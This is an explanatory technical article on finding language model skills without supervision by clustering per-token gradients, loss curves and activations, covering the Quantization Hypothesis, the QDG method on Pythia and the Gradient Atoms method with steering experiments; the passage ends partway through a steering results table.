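# Unsupervised discovery of language model skills by clustering gradients, losses and activations

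## What the methods look for and the steps they share

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its predictions, and abilities such as closing a bracket or adding two numbers form without anyone programming them in. Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of methods for identifying these abilities without listing them in advance. Researchers collect many of the model's predictions, describe each one by a measurement taken from the model, and use a clustering algorithm to group predictions with similar measurements. They hope that each group will reflect one ability the model has learned.

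### One prediction and what it offers to measure

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token to be predicted, together with the text before it, makes up one *sample*. For example, the text might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the token to be predicted "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences of this form to study GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and gave it a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

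The loss on a sample measures how badly the model predicted it. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 49% gives a loss of about 0.71 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and 90% gives about 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text, but the loss is distributed very unevenly across tokens. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on each token for Pythia, a family of openly released models of different sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model had given the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

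The methods also use gradients and activations. The gradient lists how fast the loss on this sample would change with a small change to each weight in the network. For GPT-2 small, the list has 124 million entries, and changing the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient makes "Mary" more likely. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as the text passes through its layers. Unlike the weights, they change from one text to the next. They can be computed from the text so far, but the gradient also requires the correct next token.

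### Starting from a task, or from the model

Wang and colleagues started from a task they called indirect object identification. They wrote 15 templates to generate sentences for it and traced the prediction backwards through the network. They found a circuit, a small part of the network that is mostly responsible for one behaviour, made up of 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They picked this task because it is linguistically meaningful and has a simple solution, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. That is a sensible reason, but it meant the study could only explain a behaviour that people already knew how to describe.

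*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) criticises methods that trace a behaviour back to the training documents behind it, because they need the behaviour as input and so cannot find one that nobody thought to ask about. Those unanticipated behaviours are the ones that matter to someone auditing a model.

A task with one name may also involve several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, among them addition and indirect object identification, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They located a circuit for each variant and checked whether it still reproduced the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task. Across three models and 136 pairs, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 cases, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. The one-way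 cases are hard to interpret, since one mechanism may contain the other. The 7 cases without transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and none of them involved addition.

A circuit can score well on a whole dataset and still combine two separate mechanisms, and the usual workflow does not detect this. When Rai and colleagues used a dataset made up of half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box, they obtained a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. By contrast, the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions.

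*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) calls the task-first approach "top-down" and the alternative "bottom-up". The main assumption of the bottom-up approach is that samples the model handles in the same way produce similar measurements. Michaud and colleagues argue that if the model uses one internal module for two predictions, the gradients on that module's weights should be nonzero and similar for both, and close to zero on the weights of modules that neither prediction uses. They call gradient similarity a crude proxy. Researchers also have considerable control over the outcome, because they choose the texts, the measurement and usually the number of groups.

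### Skills and quanta

A *skill*, in the loose sense, is an ability that improves prediction on many samples. Skills may have blurry boundaries, and a model may learn one only partly. A *quantum* (plural *quanta*) is a stricter notion, which Michaud and colleagues define as an indivisible module that a model has either learned or not learned, such as one that retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm. Their Quantization Hypothesis holds that what models learn breaks down into quanta.

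Michaud and colleagues borrow two more terms from genetics. A *monogenic* sample depends on a single quantum, as some inherited diseases depend on a single gene, and a *polygenic* sample depends on several. As evidence, they show how the loss on individual tokens changes as models get bigger. For some tokens it drops abruptly at one size, but for most it falls at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic if quanta exist at all. They concede that an abrupt drop could be noise, since they had not compared several training runs at each size.

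The "Mary" example shows that the strict notion is hard to apply. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has separate heads for noticing the repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the other name to the output. It also uses induction heads, which were already known for continuing repeated sequences. The definition does not determine whether this circuit is one quantum or four.

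### Four steps

The methods differ, but they all follow the same four steps: choose samples, compute a signature for each, compare and cluster the signatures, and interpret the clusters.

The choice of samples limits what a method can find. Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 tokens on which a small Pythia model had a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the right token a probability above 90%. This filter would exclude a sample on which a model gives "Mary" 49%, as well as the badly predicted tokens that make up most of the average loss. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) drew 60,000 samples from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, for a total of 780,000. Rosser used 5,000 whole documents, each an instruction with its response, and notes that so few may miss rare behaviours.

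A *signature* is the vector of measurements that represents a sample in all later steps. The methods use four kinds of signature, and closeness between samples means something different for each.

| Signature | What researchers record for a sample | Two samples are close when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the loss would change with each weight | The same small change to the weights would improve both predictions |
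| Loss curve | The loss at a series of points during training | The model improved on both at the same times |
| Response to data | How each part of the model responds when the sample counts for slightly more in the data | The same parts respond in the same way |
| Activation | The numbers inside the network as it processes the text | The network represents the two texts alike |

Michaud and colleagues cluster by gradients, as does Rosser. Kangaslahti and colleagues use loss curves, and Gordon and colleagues use responses to data, which they call susceptibilities. Clustering by activation predates these studies. Gordon and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Dalvi and colleagues found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, an earlier language model.

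Each kind of closeness can mislead in a different way. For instance, Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that if two unrelated abilities appear at the same moment in training, their samples will wrongly fall into one cluster.

The choice of what to cluster by can greatly affect how well a method recovers skills. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tests this on LEGO, a synthetic dataset with skills built into it. Clustering samples by the trained model's internal vector for the last token recovered the skills with 38.4% accuracy, compared with 24.8% for the same vector from a model not yet trained on the dataset. The researchers then trained ten models on different mixtures of the skills, evaluated each at 120 points during training, and clustered the samples by those results. This raised accuracy to 61.0%, but many samples were still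 in the wrong group, even though LEGO is far tidier than ordinary text.

Researchers often compare two signatures by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and it does not depend on their lengths. A clustering algorithm then groups the signatures. Finally, someone reads the members of each cluster and describes what they have in common. Gordon and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, propose the labels and then checked them by hand. Labelling relies on judgement, and a reader who looks for a theme in a few short extracts will often find one.

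### How the clustering algorithms work

*K-means* needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each round can only reduce the sum of squared distances between points and their centres, so the process eventually stops, but the result can depend on where the centres started. K-means works best on compact, rounded groups.

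*Spectral clustering* can find groups with more irregular shapes. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes how the method first builds a graph in which each sample is a node and each link has a weight w<sub>ij</sub>, the similarity of samples i and j. It then computes L = D − W, where W is the matrix of these weights and D is the diagonal matrix of the total link weight at each node. If each sample i is assigned a number f<sub>i</sub>, then fᵀLf = ½ Σ w<sub>ij</sub>(f<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>j</sub>)², which is small when strongly linked samples have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that keep this sum small. The method uses k of these eigenvectors as new coordinates for the samples and runs k-means on those coordinates. In the ideal case, where the graph consists of k unconnected pieces, all the samples in a piece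 have the same coordinates.

*HDBSCAN* looks for dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes the algorithm and a way to speed it up. For each point, the algorithm takes the distance to, say, the tenth nearest neighbour, which is short where points are dense. It then redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two neighbour distances. This pushes isolated points away from everything else. As the algorithm lowers a distance threshold, the data split into fragments. It treats fragments below a chosen minimum size as stray points and larger ones as new clusters. It keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of thresholds and labels the remaining points as noise. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose HDBSCAN partly because it sets outliers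 aside.

McInnes and Healy reserve "clustering" for methods that can leave points out, and use "partitioning" for methods that assign every point to a group. The distinction matters here because standard k-means and spectral clustering will return 400 groups even from random noise when set to find 400.

All three algorithms perform *hard clustering*, which puts each sample in at most one cluster. This suits monogenic samples. Michaud and colleagues used it, but admit that treating their tokens as monogenic is "likely unrealistic". Kangaslahti and colleagues avoid the restriction by splitting each sample's loss change into parts, one for each of several directions of movement in the weights, and clustering each part separately, so that one token can belong to several clusters. Rosser avoids it by writing each document's gradient as a sum of a few shared components, and sparse autoencoders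 do something similar with activations.

Choosing the *granularity*, meaning how finely a method divides the samples, is a separate problem. Adding clusters always improves the fit, even when every sample ends up in its own useless cluster, so researchers cannot choose the number of clusters by fit. Michaud and colleagues show examples from a run with 400 clusters and say that the right number is unclear beforehand. Rosser's components include three for correcting grammar and five for writing code. Whether a method finds one coding skill or five may depend on the granularity setting as much as on the model.

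### What a cluster has to show

Getting clusters is therefore easy, and their existence proves little. Four tests bear on whether they are units of the model's own behaviour.

Clusters should reflect more than surface text. A cluster in which every sample ends in "Mary" might capture indirect objects, women's names, or only the word "Mary". Michaud and colleagues report that most of their clusters involve predicting the same token, though on inspection usually for a coherent reason. A cluster that includes "Mary" and "Tom" when both are indirect objects, but excludes "Mary" at the start of a letter, would be better evidence of a skill.

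Clusters should also be stable across changes in the random seed, settings, texts or model. Gordon and colleagues found their results robust to reasonable changes in settings, but acknowledge that other settings could move the cluster boundaries.

Researchers can also compare the clusters with skills that people have already named. Where labels exist, such as parts of speech or carrying a digit in addition, they can count how often the members of a cluster share one. A good match suggests that the method works. A poor match is ambiguous, because the method may have failed or may have found something that has no name yet, as it was meant to do.

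The hardest test of a cluster is whether it corresponds to a mechanism, meaning that its samples depend on the same parts of the network and other samples do not. Michaud and colleagues do not claim this for their clusters, which they offer as examples for further study. Circuits are an unreliable standard for this test, though they are the obvious thing to compare clusters with. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a task's circuit should recur from example to example and differ from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole components failed the second requirement, because disabling one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied widely between examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that circuits with different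 structures can carry out the same computation, so two clusters with different circuits may still share a mechanism.

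## Clustering tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues' clustering algorithm, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), groups samples by gradient to try to find individual quanta in a real model. Quanta are meant to explain a puzzle about scale. In many studies, a network's average loss falls smoothly as researchers add weights or training data. The fall follows a power law, meaning that the loss is proportional to the number of weights or training samples raised to a fixed negative power. Yet larger models often have individual abilities that smaller ones lack. The Quantization Hypothesis offers a way for both observations to be true.

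### From discrete skills to a smooth curve

The hypothesis has three parts:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and which of them a model has learned determines how well it predicts.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and a larger network gets further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

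To get from these to a scaling law, suppose that the k-th quantum helps on a randomly chosen sample with probability

p<sub>k</sub> = k<sup>−(α+1)</sup> / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k<sup>−(α+1)</sup> over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that every sample is monogenic, with an average loss of b before the model learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an expected loss of

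L<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>k≤n</sub> a p<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>k>n</sub> b p<sub>k</sub> = a + (b − a) Σ<sub>k>n</sub> p<sub>k</sub>.

The last sum is the share of samples whose quantum the model still lacks. When n is large, the integral of k<sup>−(α+1)</sup> from n to infinity, which equals n<sup>−α</sup>/α, approximates the sum of k<sup>−(α+1)</sup> over the missing quanta. This gives

L<sub>n</sub> ≈ a + (b − a) n<sup>−α</sup> / (α ζ(α+1)).

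So the loss above the floor a falls as n<sup>−α</sup>. Each quantum causes an abrupt drop in loss on its own samples, but there are so many quanta that the average loss looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues assume that a and b are the same for every quantum, but they also try other choices and still get power laws, in one case with a small logarithmic correction.

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the number of weights N, and the loss above the floor falls as N<sup>−α</sup>. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from D training samples is roughly proportional to D<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>, and the loss above the floor falls as D<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the number of weights. With α that small, halving the loss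 above the floor would take more than 4,000 times as many quanta, and most of them would be very rare.

The researchers first tested the reasoning on "multitask sparse parity", a dataset built to satisfy the hypothesis. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which three task bits matter. The network has to predict whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. Each control bit therefore defines its own subtask, and the researchers made the subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for common subtasks, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. The measured exponents matched the theory only roughly. For training steps, the exponent was about 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, because the network learned many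 subtasks faster than the theory assumes.

The evidence from language is weaker. The exponent of 0.083 comes from six Pythia models, because Michaud and colleagues left out the seventh and largest, which did not fit the trend. Losses in the parity data concentrate at two values because each subtask is either solved or unsolved, but the losses of real tokens do not. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is "probably" that everything a model learns is discrete. They concede that treating scaling as one smooth process could be simpler than supposing that most tokens depend on many hidden quanta. They also treat the quanta as independent, although a model may have to learn some skills before others.

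Newer work on scaling still uses a version of the idea. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, repeating the text during training, and compared formulas for the resulting loss. Their own formula, SoftQ, fitted best, including better than a "Quanta" formula that Michaud had published the same year. SoftQ draws on the view of scaling as the learning of skills, and it lets model size and data limit the loss jointly. In the 2023 theory they set two separate limits, which Michaud and colleagues had already listed as a weakness. Even a perfect fit would not establish that quanta exist, because several theories without them also lead to power laws, so researchers have to look for quanta inside a model.

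### How QDG works

QDG starts from a trained model and a set of samples, and goes through five steps:

1. For each sample i, compute the gradient g<sub>i</sub> of the loss with respect to the model's weights.
2. Divide g<sub>i</sub> by its own length, which gives a vector ĝ<sub>i</sub> of length 1.
3. For each pair of samples, take the dot product C<sub>ij</sub> = ĝ<sub>i</sub> · ĝ<sub>j</sub>, which is the cosine similarity of the two gradients.
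4. Convert the cosine into an angular similarity, Ĉ<sub>ij</sub> = 1 − arccos(C<sub>ij</sub>)/π. This is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
5. Run spectral clustering with Ĉ<sub>ij</sub> as the weight of the link between samples i and j.

Normalising matters because the length of a gradient depends heavily on how confident the model already is. Let p be the probability of the right token and m = ln(p/(1−p)) its log-odds. The loss −ln p changes with m at the rate −(1−p), so the gradient of the loss is −(1−p) times the gradient of m. The factor 1−p is 0.09 when p is 91% and 0.01 when p is 99%. Two samples whose log-odds have the same gradient could therefore have loss gradients that point in the same direction but differ ninefold in length. Converting the cosines to angles avoids negative values, which spectral clustering does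 not allow as link weights.

To illustrate the steps, suppose there is a model with four weights and a set of four samples. In two of the samples, the model must predict the next number, once in a list of songs and once in a list of chapters. In the other two, it must predict a line break, once in a software licence and once in a manual.

| Sample | Gradient | Length | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
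| Song number | (0.04, 0.03, 0, 0) | 0.05 | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| Chapter number | (0.003, 0.004, 0, 0) | 0.005 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| Licence line break | (0, 0, 0.02, 0) | 0.02 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Manual line break | (0, 0, 0.006, 0.008) | 0.01 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

Without normalisation, the straight-line distance between the two number samples is 0.045, while the chapter number is only 0.011 from the manual line break. Clustering the raw gradients by distance could easily group the chapter number with the line break just because both gradients are short.

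After normalisation, the two number samples have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. That is an angle of 16.3 degrees and an angular similarity of 1 − 16.3/180 = 0.91. The two line breaks have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of 53.1 degrees and an angular similarity of 0.70. A number sample and a line break share no weights, so their cosine is 0 and their angular similarity is 0.5.

Spectral clustering then assigns a number f<sub>i</sub> to each sample and looks for the assignments with the lowest scores. The score is fᵀLf divided by the sum of the squares of f, where L is the graph matrix described earlier. Giving all four samples the same number scores 0, but this is true of any graph. The next best assignment gives 1 to both number samples and −1 to both line breaks, and scores 2. Separating the licence from the manual scores 2.41, and separating the songs from the chapters 2.82. To find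 two clusters, the algorithm uses the two lowest-scoring assignments as coordinates. This puts the number samples at one point and the line breaks at another, so k-means separates them easily.

We can now add a polygenic sample, a line break at the end of a numbered item, with the gradient (0.008, 0.006, 0.01, 0). It has exactly the same angular similarity, 0.75, to the song number and the licence line break. Hard clustering allows only one cluster per sample and places this one with the numbers, mainly because the two number samples are more alike than the two line breaks, so a sample close to one number is close to both. If most real tokens are polygenic, many of QDG's assignments may be of this kind.

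The weight of 0.5 between unrelated samples can also cause problems in large datasets. For example, if the members of a 25-sample cluster in a dataset of 10,000 have cosines of 0.5 with one another and 0 with everything else, each member's links have a total weight of about 16 within the cluster and about 4,990 outside it. If every outside link had a weight of exactly 0.5, the useful assignments would not change. But real gradients are noisy, and even small irregularities across thousands of outside links can blur the edges of a cluster.

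### The Pythia experiment and what it leaves out

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on 10,000 tokens from the test portion of the Pile, using the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights apart from its embeddings. They had to use a small model because the method needs so much computation and memory. The gradients form a table of about 190 billion numbers, which would fill some 760 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the method needs a similarity for each of 50 million pairs of tokens. Computing the similarities took a few hours on one NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Doubling the number of tokens would quadruple the number of pairs. The experiment cannot find skills that only larger models learn. It will also miss rare skills, since a skill used on one eligible token in 10,000 would on average appear once in the sample.

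The researchers gave two reasons for keeping only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, leaving nothing to cluster by. They also had an intuition that tokens with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic. The first reason is sound, but the filter also excludes tokens that even a good model can't predict with confidence. After "She went to the", a good model spreads its probability over many places, so even a sensible continuation will have a high loss. This makes it hard to find skills that narrow down the options without identifying a single token. Fixed phrases, numbering and page layout will be overrepresented, because their context often leaves only one plausible next token.

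Michaud and colleagues also removed samples that a model can solve by copying, which they identified by checking whether the last two tokens of the context and the token to be predicted had already occurred together earlier in the text. Such samples are very common, and the researchers feared that they would crowd out other skills. The second reason is more troubling for the method, because QDG had trouble grouping these samples together in early experiments. Copying by induction heads is one of the better understood mechanisms in language models, so it would have made a good test. The filter is also incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge, since it catches only exact repeats of three tokens.

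They used only the gradients of the weights in the attention layers and the MLP layers, which process each position separately. They left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors at the start, and the unembedding weights, which turn the final vectors into predictions. These weights are numerous, and their gradients may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation in between. Leaving them out hides anything the model learned by changing how it represents a particular token. The signature still reflects the predicted token, however, because the error signal for every inner layer passes back through the unembedding weights. They also left out the layer-norm weights, which help to rescale activations between layers, because these carried less information about the clusters in toy experiments.

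The last choice was the number of clusters, which was set to 400, or 25 samples per cluster on average. Michaud and colleagues tried many other numbers when they studied cluster sizes, and found that the sizes followed the predicted power law only very roughly.

### What the clusters contain

Michaud and colleagues could recognise a theme in many, but not all, of the 400 clusters. In cluster 50, the theme is continuing a numerical sequence. Its published examples include a numbered list of Spanish-language songs, a table of contents, a dental scale that starts at 0 for a sound tooth, a court opinion that lists a city's arguments as (1), (2), (3) and (4), and computer code with message codes from 0x0a to 0x0f (10 to 15 in base 16). These texts share little vocabulary or formatting, and the token to be predicted differs from one to the next. Clustering by surface resemblance would be unlikely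 to group them, so cluster 50 is the best evidence that QDG can pick up something more abstract.

Cluster 100 is harder to assess. In its samples, the model predicts a line break in text with a limited line length, such as calculator instructions in capital letters or a licence at the top of a program. Doing this well requires a real skill, because the model has to keep some track of how long the current line is. But every sample also ends in the same token, which could explain the cluster instead. Line length could be credited only if line breaks that occur for other reasons, such as those after a title, fell into other clusters.

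Michaud and colleagues do not say how many clusters were coherent. They judged this by reading the samples, and they chose which clusters to show. They display part of the similarity matrix with its rows in cluster order, so that clusters appear as bright blocks along the diagonal, and note that other clusters are less distinct than those in this part. They do not report clustering the same samples by text alone or by the gradients of an untrained model, which would have shown how much the trained model's gradients contribute.

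They also applied QDG to TinyStories-33M, which was trained on simple children's stories. They again used 10,000 samples and 400 clusters, but raised the loss limit to 1 bit, so the model only had to give the correct token a probability above 50%. Many clusters reflect simple repeated patterns. In cluster 31, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a", which is how many of the stories begin. The contexts are nearly identical, and a plain text search would have found the same group. Cluster 75 contains commas after time phrases such as "A few moments later" or "Soon", and cluster 77 contains opening quotation marks after phrases such as "Jack answered,".

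In cluster 11, by contrast, the model supplies a noun that the story has already mentioned. In one story, Lily must not touch a sunflower, and the model completes the word "sunflower" when she rides past it the next day. In others, it supplies "wagon" when Tim gets his wagon back and "door" when a little boy opens one. The words differ, but each time the model has to identify which earlier object the sentence refers to. QDG had trouble with copying in Pythia, but it did group these samples, which also involve repeating an earlier word. One cluster does not show that it can do so reliably.

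### Whether similar gradients mean a shared mechanism

The argument for QDG is that tokens predicted using the same modules should have similar gradients. Clustering relies on the converse, that tokens with similar gradients are predicted using the same mechanism. This holds only if separate mechanisms never produce similar gradients, which Michaud and colleagues do not claim.

A gradient measures how much small changes to the weights would change a prediction, which can differ from how much the prediction relies on those weights. Suppose an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one earlier word. Small changes to the weights that direct its attention will barely change where it attends, so the gradient on those weights is close to zero, even if the prediction would fail without the head. The weights that determine what the head copies can still have a large gradient, so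 QDG may detect only part of the mechanism. Restricting QDG to confident predictions could make this more common.

Samples can also share a mechanism and still have dissimilar gradients. For a single layer at a single position in the text, the gradient is a product of two vectors, the activation that enters the layer and an error signal that measures how the layer's output affects the loss. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between the activations multiplied by the cosine between the error signals. If the cosine is 0.9 for the activations but only 0.1 for the error signals, the result is 0.09, and the samples look unrelated. This is a simplification, because a full gradient combines many positions and layers, but two samples usually need both similar activations and similar error signals to count as similar.

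Samples that rely on the same mechanism may still have dissimilar gradients. When a model copies "Mary" in one text and "Tom" in another, the same heads may do the copying, but the error signals favour different words. This could be why QDG struggled with copying in Pythia, although Michaud and colleagues do not offer an explanation. Clustering by gradients can also group samples that share a predicted token, because their error signals may agree even where the mechanisms differ.

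The parity data allow a direct check of the method because the correct groups are known. Michaud and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on the 500 subtasks and collected 10,000 samples that it solved almost perfectly. On average, gradients were more similar for samples from the same subtask than for samples from different subtasks. This supports the method, but the test is easy. Each subtask has its own control bit, and a weight attached to an input bit has a gradient of zero whenever that bit is off. The gradients of samples from different subtasks therefore don't overlap on the control-bit weights, whatever the network computes afterwards. Anyone could also sort these samples correctly by looking at the control bits, which have no equivalent in ordinary text.

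Noise in the gradients adds to the problem. To study clustering errors, Michaud and colleagues simulated gradients as a fixed pattern for each subtask plus random noise. The simulation best resembled the Pythia results when the noise was twice as large as the pattern. At that level, two samples of the same subtask would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, or an angular similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for unrelated samples. The simulation is crude and they judged the match by eye, but it suggests that much of each gradient QDG compares is specific to the individual sample. They describe the method as "neither very principled nor scalable" and expect that others could develop much better ones.

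## Grouping training documents by their gradients

Researchers can reduce the noise in single-token gradients by computing the gradient on a whole training document, such as an instruction with its response. They mostly do this to study what a model learned from fine-tuning, in which an already trained model is trained further on a smaller collection of documents, or to improve the fine-tuning itself.

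### What averaging over a document does

A document's loss is the average loss over its tokens, so if its T tokens have gradients g<sub>1</sub> to g<sub>T</sub>, its gradient is (1/T) Σ g<sub>t</sub>. Suppose each token's gradient consists of a part that all the document's tokens share, plus some noise. Averaging preserves the shared part and shrinks independent noise by a factor of √T. If the noise is twice as long as the shared part, as in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, averaging over 100 tokens raises the cosine between related gradients from 0.2 to 1/(1 + 4/100) = 0.96.

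Real documents will gain less than this, because the words in a document are related and so the noise is unlikely to be independent. *LESS* (2024), which presents a method for selecting fine-tuning data by gradient, makes this point about a similar model, which it uses to explain why longer responses tend to have shorter gradients. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) suggests instead that longer responses contain more tokens that contribute little. Under either explanation, length distorts comparisons, so documents selected by unnormalised gradients in the *LESS* experiments averaged only 11 to 20 tokens, compared with 105 for random selection.

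Averaging also emphasizes what most of the tokens have in common, such as the kind of task, the layout or the style. If a model needs to work out that the next word is "Mary" once in a 100-token response, the gradient for that prediction is only one of the 100 being averaged. Document gradients are therefore better suited to finding kinds of task and response than the narrow skills that QDG looks for. One-word answers are an exception, since their gradient is close to that of a single token.

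### How Gradient Atoms works

Rosser's method, Gradient Atoms, breaks document gradients down into shared directions called atoms. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on 5,000 instruction-response pairs covering arithmetic, grammar correction, code, creative writing and other tasks. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Rosser added these matrices only to the attention layers, for a total of 2.2 million weights in 136 modules. Each document's gradient covers only these weights, so the method cannot detect anything that would require changing the MLP layers.

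The next step is preconditioning. The loss is far more sensitive to some directions of weight change than to others, and without preconditioning the most sensitive directions would dominate every comparison. For each module, an approximation called EKFAC estimates these directions and gives each one an eigenvalue λ, which is large when the loss is sensitive to that direction. Rosser keeps the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues and divides the gradient's component along each by √λ, with a small constant added to λ to avoid dividing by zero.

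For example, two documents might have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), in directions with eigenvalues 100 and 1. Their cosine is 0.98, because both have a large first component. Preconditioning turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The difference in the second direction now counts as much as the similarity in the first. This is useful if the first direction reflects something common to nearly all documents, but it can also magnify noise in directions that hardly matter.

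Each document now has 6,800 numbers, 50 for each module, which Rosser scales to a total length of 1. Sparse dictionary learning then looks for a set of atoms d<sub>j</sub> and coefficients a<sub>ij</sub> such that each document's vector ĝ<sub>i</sub> is approximately Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>d<sub>j</sub>, with most coefficients equal to zero. In its standard form, the algorithm minimises

½ Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖ĝ<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>d<sub>j</sub>‖² + β Σ<sub>i,j</sub> |a<sub>ij</sub>|.

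The first term measures how badly the atoms reproduce the documents. The second penalizes the use of atoms, with strength β, so an atom gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the fit enough.

This is how one document can belong to several units. The line break at the end of a numbered item can belong with both the numbers and the line breaks, whereas QDG's clustering had to put it in one group. The normalised gradient of this line break is about (0.57, 0.42, 0.71, 0). If the dictionary contains a number atom (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and a line-break atom (0, 0, 1, 0), the gradient is 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the second. With β at 0.1, both coefficients shrink to 0.61 but stay above zero. Similarly, a response that lists Python functions in bullet points can use one atom for code and another for bulleted lists.

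Rosser set the number of atoms to 500 and β to 0.1, which gave a median of about 100 documents per atom. If the average is similar, each document uses about ten atoms. With β at 0.01, the typical atom included about half of all the documents and blended unrelated patterns. With β at 1, every coefficient was zero. This was inevitable because the documents have length 1 and the atoms have length at most 1, so no atom could improve the fit by more than the penalty for using it. Only two settings are therefore informative, and the number of documents per atom differed 25-fold between them.

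The method also needs much less compute than QDG, because it doesn't compare every pair of documents. Extracting the gradients took 170 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, and the remaining steps took about 25 minutes on CPUs, not counting the EKFAC estimates.

### What the atoms contain

Rosser measures an atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the gradients, before any preconditioning, of the 20 documents that use it most. Only 5 of the 500 atoms have a coherence above 0.5, and 43 (8.6%) are above 0.1. The five most coherent atoms cover short factual answers (0.73), grammar correction (0.67), yes/no answers (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting items into categories (0.61). The short-answer atom groups trivia questions that have one-word or numeric answers. Rosser concludes that atoms reflect how the model responds rather than the subject of the response.

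That conclusion fits the descriptions, but the groups may partly reflect the length and layout of the responses. Four of the top five atoms involve very short or formulaic responses, while long-form writing scores only 0.15. Documents that all answer "Yes" or "No" will have similar gradients partly because the model is predicting the same few tokens in each. Sorting the documents by response length and layout might produce some of the same groups, but Rosser does not report trying this.

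The other 457 atoms have a coherence below 0.1. Rosser describes only the seven most coherent. Some are broad mixtures, such as code execution combined with classification, or general-knowledge questions. Others have a recognisable theme, such as filling in a missing word or forming plurals. The remaining 450 have no published description and could be mixtures, noise or unrecognised skills.

A low coherence score is weak evidence that an atom is meaningless, because the score compares whole gradients. If two gradients of length 1 each have a component of length 0.3 from the same atom and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The score is therefore higher for documents dominated by a single atom, even though the method is meant to handle documents that use several. Rosser also gives no score for 20 documents picked at random, so it is hard to tell how far 0.1 is above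 chance.

### Steering the model with atoms

An atom is a direction in the space of weights, so researchers can test it by moving the weights along it. Rosser converted five atoms back into changes to the LoRA weights and applied each at five strengths, in both directions because the sign of an atom is arbitrary. For each atom, the test used 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour being tested. Rosser counted how often the behaviour appeared using a simple text-matching rule, such as checking for at least two lines that start with a bullet.

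| Behaviour | Coherence | Unsteered rate | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
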